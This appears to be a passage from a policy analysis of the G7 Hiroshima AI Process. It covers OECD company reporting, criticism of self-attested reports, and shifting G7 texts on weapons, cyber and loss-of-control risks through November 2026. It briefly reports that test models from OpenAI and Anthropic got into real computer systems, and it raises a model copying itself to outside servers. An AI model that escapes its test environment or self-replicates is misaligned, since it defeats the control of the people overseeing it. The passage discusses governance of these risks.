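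- **Chinese developers** probably can't take part. The OECD accepts only organizations from its own member countries, from members of GPAI or from countries that have adopted its recommendation on AI.

The absence of reports from Meta and Mistral is unfortunate because both have released model weights for anyone to download. A developer cannot recall released weights, so outsiders have more reason to ask what it tested beforehand. But a missing report is weak evidence about a company's practices, because the company may publish the same information elsewhere, as Anthropic does.

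Some of the missing companies may still report. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 organizations that had pledged to use version 2.0 by its launch, and fewer than half had used it by mid-November. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September to include them in its next analysis, but in November its *Inside AI risk management* gave the cut-off as 15 January 2027.

The clearest results so far concern agents. *Governing agentic AI*, an OECD article of 1 December by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, reports that 26 of the 31 organizations build or deploy them. Twenty of the 26 describe specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight assess the whole system, including the model and the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. These figures are relevant to tool use and physical systems, two of the code's concerns, and to loss of control. The companies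 reported these practices themselves, and nobody has checked whether the assessments work.

One of the organizations has fewer than ten employees, almost certainly too few to build a frontier model. It examines each AI tool "for its agentic surface", meaning the other tools and connections the system can reach and "what it could do without human action". OpenAI's report treats autonomy mainly as a model capability, which outside experts measure before release, while the small firm treats it as a matter of permissions. The firm can refuse to connect a model to its email or its clients' files, but it can't easily change the information a model contains about pathogens or software flaws.

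The code's third item, on physical systems and critical infrastructure, requires both approaches because much of the risk depends on what customers connect to a model. Unlike the code, the reporting framework now covers users as well as developers, and the October list includes RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. The part users play in this risk is probably the best argument for welcoming so many organizations that will never train a dangerous model.

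### The dispute over the reports' value

The main criticism is that a company can complete a report without naming the risks it faces. In the MIT FutureTech study *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe the framework as an initial attempt at standard reporting that remains voluntary, self-attested and unverified. They argue that companies should have to state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. Version 2.0 doesn't require this, so a company could tick the boxes for red-teaming, incident reports and international standards without identifying a single risk.

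Saeri and colleagues also examined which AI risks companies mention when they can choose, by searching the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks, which they counted as one risk, were among the five that companies acknowledged most. But almost no company acknowledged dangerous capabilities, a category that includes a model's ability to spread by itself. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

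The sample leaves out private companies, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company may manage a risk that it never mentions in public. Even so, the pattern suggests that open questions are least adequate for self-replication and loss of control. Many companies will bring up weapons and cyberattacks unprompted, but they are much less likely to bring up these two subjects, on which the OECD's questions are vaguest.

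Defenders of the framework value it mainly as a common format. Amanda Craig of Microsoft, in a statement released by the OECD (2025), said that it could simplify reporting and help align organizations as expectations develop. Salesforce similarly says in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that the framework reduces fragmentation in AI governance. Both companies would save work if governments accepted one report instead of many, but readers would also benefit from having the answers in one place.

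Bogen and colleagues share some of this optimism. They think public reports can help companies learn from one another, let business customers compare products and give researchers a picture of the whole industry. They also found that writing a report can lead a company to coordinate its teams or improve weak procedures. But they conclude that public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure good risk management, and they want stronger ways to verify the information.

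The framework also reaches firms that no comparable law covers. The EU's binding duties on systemic risk apply only to the most capable models, which most of the 31 organizations don't make. Without a voluntary framework, a Japanese telephone company or a French start-up might not report on these subjects at all. This is a good defence of the framework for bias, privacy and the safe use of agents. It is less convincing for weapons and self-replication, because the companies that matter most for those risks are few and well known, and some of them have not reported.

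Saeri and colleagues compare AI reporting with the history of climate reporting. Companies first published emissions figures voluntarily and in inconsistent formats. Researchers collected the figures, a common framework followed in 2017, and some governments later made reporting compulsory. When Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors. The comparison supports the OECD's framework as a first step, but the cuts followed a legal requirement, and emissions are easier to measure than the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon.

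Companies seem ambivalent about being compared. Bogen and colleagues report that researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first participants and proposed scoring or ranking the reports, but the proposal met with objections. A ranking could reward good writing over good safety work, and a company that disclosed a worrying test result might score worse than one that never ran the test. Checking every report would also be expensive and might discourage companies from taking part.

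More simply, the OECD could list the code's seven risks in the questionnaire and ask, for each, whether the organization has tested for it, who ran the test and where the results are. A small firm could tick "not applicable" for most of them. A frontier developer could still leave self-replication blank, but readers would see the omission.

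## G7 statements from 2024 to 2026

While the OECD collected reports from companies, the G7 governments kept issuing their own statements on AI. In 2024 and 2025 the focus of these statements shifted from the risks of AI towards its wider use. In 2026 the G7 again named weapons and cyberattacks as risks, and in October a G7 text included loss of control, apparently for the first time.

### The turn to adoption

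The G7's industry and digital ministers met in northern Italy in March 2024. According to Jiji Press' *G7、「広島プロセス」推進 半導体確保へ作業部会* (2024) ("G7 to Promote 'Hiroshima Process', Working Group to Secure Semiconductors"), they promised to advance the Hiroshima Process and to discuss how to check whether developers followed the code of conduct. Most of their other plans aimed to get more people to use AI. A summary by 総務省, Japan's communications ministry, lists training for small firms, a study of what helps or hinders those firms in adopting AI, and support for developing countries, especially in Africa.

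According to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, Pope Francis joined the leaders' session on AI in Apulia that June. He called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. These weapons are a grave risk, but the risk comes from armies, while the Hiroshima code covers what developers should do with their models. In October the ministers met again at Como and concentrated on AI in public services (G7, 2024), though they still described their aim as safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

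The word "safe" disappeared from this formula in 2025. In June, at Kananaskis in Canada, the leaders called for the adoption of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" in their Statement on AI for Prosperity (G7, 2025). Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the statement never uses the word "safety". The leaders worried mainly about the strain on power grids and about some people missing out on the technology. They did not mention deepfake fraud or biological threats. The G7 Research Group counted 47 commitments on AI in the statement, only eight of which included any recognition of risk.

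The ministers took the same approach in Montréal in December. Their declaration (G7, 2025) has a section called "Artificial Intelligence for Growth", and they added a separate *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) on small and medium-sized enterprises. They discussed pandemics as a problem of medical supplies and research, and did not mention that AI might help someone cause one.

The December text still referred to the Hiroshima Process. The ministers said they had built on it by publishing a toolkit for small firms that deploy AI, and they valued the reporting framework for "facilitating user trust". The G7 had written the code in 2023 to make developers look for dangers, but two years later it was presenting the follow-up work mainly as a way to make customers comfortable with AI.

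### The argument that democracies were retreating

Kraus sees the prosperity statement as one sign of a broad retreat from AI safety among democracies. His other evidence includes:

- the Paris AI summit of 2025, the successor to Bletchley and Seoul, where US Vice-President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement;
- the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes, both of which dropped "safety" from their titles;
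- the Munich Security Conference, where nobody replaced a 2024 pledge by AI companies to protect elections after it expired;
- NATO's plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, which accepts some extra risk for the sake of speed;
- the European Commission's withdrawal of its proposed law on liability for AI.

He considers the change of American president a major cause. The Hiroshima list also lost its most likely sponsor through that change. Kraus quotes Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, as saying that the G7 code was "built heavily upon" the companies' 2023 commitments.

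The Trump administration's published objections were mostly to the societal part of AI safety. Its AI Action Plan recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from official American guidance on AI risk, and Kraus notes that all three subjects appear in the G7 code. The plan also criticized vague codes of conduct "that promote cultural agendas". These objections do not apply to testing whether a model can help make nerve agents. The leaders dropped weapons risks along with the societal items, which suggests that American hostility to the societal items was not the only obstacle. Kraus's other explanations include competition with China, American resentment of foreign regulation, and other leaders' wish to avoid another quarrel with Trump.

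Kraus does not blame Trump for everything. In late 2023, around the time France agreed to the Hiroshima code, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose AI and calling for voluntary self-regulation instead. About 18 months earlier, France had proposed that EU rules cover such models. Kraus links the reversal to Mistral, which a former French digital minister co-founded. France's position was consistent with support for the Hiroshima code, which is voluntary, but it suggests that some governments accepted the list of risks partly because it would require so little of their companies.

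Kraus gives several counter-examples, which he regards as exceptions. American states were still passing AI laws, safety institutes were testing models together, and work on the International AI Safety Report continued.

Some of Kraus's evidence is also weaker than it looks, at least for catastrophic risk. When the British institute changed its name, it said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This was a retreat from societal risks that probably left the institute more time for weapons and cyberattacks. In July 2025, a month before Kraus published, the EU's experts finished a code of practice that requires its signatories to assess loss of control. The retreat was therefore real in the leaders' joint statements, where mentioning a risk commits them to almost nothing, but much less clear in the technical work.

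Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* criticised the leaders for a similar omission. It listed the theft of model weights, attacks on data centres, CBRN misuse and loss of control, and presented them all as security issues. This framing was shrewd because the G7 had kept the adjective "secure".

### The ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026

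The G7 addressed severe risks again the following spring, under the heading "Promoting Secure AI". Meeting in Paris under France's presidency, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) recognised that malicious actors might misuse AI for "malicious cyber activities" and to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They also mentioned risks from "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities" in AI systems. They did not mention self-replication or loss of control.

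Nuclear weapons, which the G7 had added to the White House's list in 2023, are missing again. The ministers gave no reason. They may have thought that AI makes little difference to nuclear weapons, or a nuclear-armed member may have preferred to discuss the subject elsewhere. The omission could also have been an oversight.

The passage is also short and contains no requests to developers. In the code, the G7 had told companies to consider these risks when testing their systems. In May 2026 the ministers only recognised that the risks exist and promised a "pro-innovation approach" to them. In the next part of the declaration, they praised openly available AI for spreading the technology and briefly mentioned the "management of possible risks". They did not connect open release with the weapons passage, although an open release cannot be undone.

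In the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), the ministers again used "safe" and "safety" only about children and other minors online, never about AI models. Yet the British government's page for the declaration lists "AI safety" as its first subject. Kraus's word count would show no change since Kananaskis, even though the ministers had put chemical and biological misuse back into a G7 text, so it is a poor measure of their concern about AI safety.

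In praising the Hiroshima Process, the ministers focused mostly on the revised reporting framework, which they called "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for making risk assessment and reporting more coherent. They did not mention the code of conduct by name or refer to its list of risks. They also planned talks with the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science on making risk assessment methods comparable. Government institutes cooperate on testing AI through this network.

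### The Evian summit and the Mythos models

The leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, during a dispute about who could use the newest American models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) ("G7 Leaders Promise Closer Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence"), the company announced on the Saturday before the summit that it was shutting off access. The company said the US government had demanded, on security grounds, that no foreigners use the models.

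Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that Anthropic did not think the restrictions were warranted. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* explains that specialists were particularly worried about Mythos because Anthropic had developed it to find flaws in code.

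In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) adds that they wanted regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about the risks. In a passage quoted by the G7 Research Group, they asked the G7's Cyber Expert Group, which brings together specialists from finance ministries and central banks, to improve such sharing "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models". The passage names neither Mythos nor the American order, though the leaders very likely had at least one of them in mind.

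They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use advanced American models. This would help European banks and software companies find flaws in their own systems before attackers did, but the scheme concerned trade and sovereignty as much as safety. ABC News focused on that side of the dispute in its headline, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The executives had a formal session with the leaders, which *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) describes as only the second for private companies at a G7 summit. The first was with internet companies in 2011.

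Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 16 October that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026). Such an exercise could cover the last item on the Hiroshima list, the chain reaction, though the officials who run it will probably focus on banks.

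### The chair's statement of 20 October 2026

That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into real computer systems during tests. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken that day with his G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026). Four weeks later, the digital ministers met online to discuss the security of frontier models, and the French presidency issued a chair's statement.

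*G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* ("G7 Digital Ministers Meet: Chair's Statement on Frontier AI Safety, Expert High-Level Group an Option"), by 春夏冬 (2026), gives the fullest account, based on the Japanese communications ministry's provisional translation. The French presidency divided the risks of frontier models into two groups. One is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss-of-control scenarios. The other is misuse by malicious actors, with the same examples as in May: cyber activity and chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

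The two texts are so alike that the French presidency must have started from the May declaration. Both open with almost the same sentence about higher productivity, better public services and advances in science and medicine. The main change to the risks is that unintended behaviour leading to loss of control has replaced "design flaws". This changes the meaning considerably, since a design flaw can be an ordinary bug. The new wording is close to that of the Bletchley declaration, in which governments wrote of "unintended issues of control" three years earlier.

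The summer's incidents may explain the edit. A model that breaks out of its test environment is a good example of unintended behaviour, and nothing comparable had come to light when the ministers met in May. But 春夏冬 does not report that the ministers or the presidency gave the incidents as a reason, so the connection is inferred from the timing.

A chair's statement carries less weight than a declaration. G7 ministers negotiate a declaration line by line and publish it jointly, as they did in May, and any member can block a phrase. The presidency writes a chair's statement on its own responsibility, and the other governments may have seen a draft but have not signed the text. France, as chair, listed frontier AI escaping human control among the risks after a meeting that the United States and all the other members attended, but the G7 as a group has not agreed to that wording.

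In the statement, only the French presidency recognizes that frontier models cross borders and that their risks are therefore "inherently global", which suggests that the members did not agree on everything. Other passages present the ministers as a group, such as the discussion of measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. 春夏冬 points out that the ministers did not discuss stopping development, although opposition politicians in Japan were asking for that.

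The presidency described the Hiroshima Process and the May declaration as the basis for closer cooperation. In practice, this again meant the reporting framework, which appears with the international testing network, the standards bodies and the OECD's working party on AI governance among the existing work that members could use. Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, said the process should be able to respond quickly to new risks. 春夏冬 thinks Japan gains from reusing existing work because it can contribute a framework it already runs, whereas creating a new organisation would start a contest over who designs and leads it.

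The closest the statement comes to creating Solomon's organisation is an option to set up a high-level group that would coordinate the G7's work, including when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI cuts across several fields. The subject is currently divided among four groups: one for digital policy, one for national cybersecurity agencies, one for financial authorities and one for diplomats who work on cyber issues. Three of the four deal with cybersecurity, and none specialises in biological weapons or the control of AI systems. It is not obvious which group would handle a developer's report that a model had copied itself onto outside servers.

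### The Paris call of 9 November

Three weeks later, a smaller group of governments went further. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories on 9 November as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, as did four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

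The call is not a G7 text, but it is easy to mistake for one because the G7 foreign ministers met in Paris the same day and issued their own *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026).

| | G7 leaders, June 2025 | G7 ministers, May 2026 | G7 chair, October 2026 | Paris call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | no | chemical, biological, radiological | chemical, biological, radiological | CBRN |
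| Cyberattacks | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Loss of control | no | no | yes, from unintended behaviour | yes, from autonomy or misalignment |
| Issued by | all members | all members | France, as chair | six governments, ten companies, four organisations |

In the call, the signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on misuse in the "cyber and CBRN domains" and on "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The term "CBRN" meant that the text again covered nuclear risks. France signed this text and chaired the talks on the other two 2026 texts, so it evidently had no objection to the term, and another government may have kept it out of the G7 texts.

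The call also repeats, nearly word for word, the October sentence about risks that are "inherently global". The chair's statement had presented this as the view of the French presidency. Five other governments have now signed the call, but Canada is the only one of them in the G7. The United States, Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan were not on the 9 November list of signatories, which remained open. All G7 members agreed to the May declaration, which omits control, but only France and Canada signed the call, so the G7's more explicit language on control has had less support from its members.

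The signatories listed the Hiroshima Process first among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for their cooperation, ahead of the Seoul commitments and the Evian meeting. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them, and to accept independent evaluation under the oversight of national authorities. The Hiroshima Process has never required either. This would be a big change for Mistral, which has yet to file its first report under the Hiroshima framework. Google, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX had not signed.
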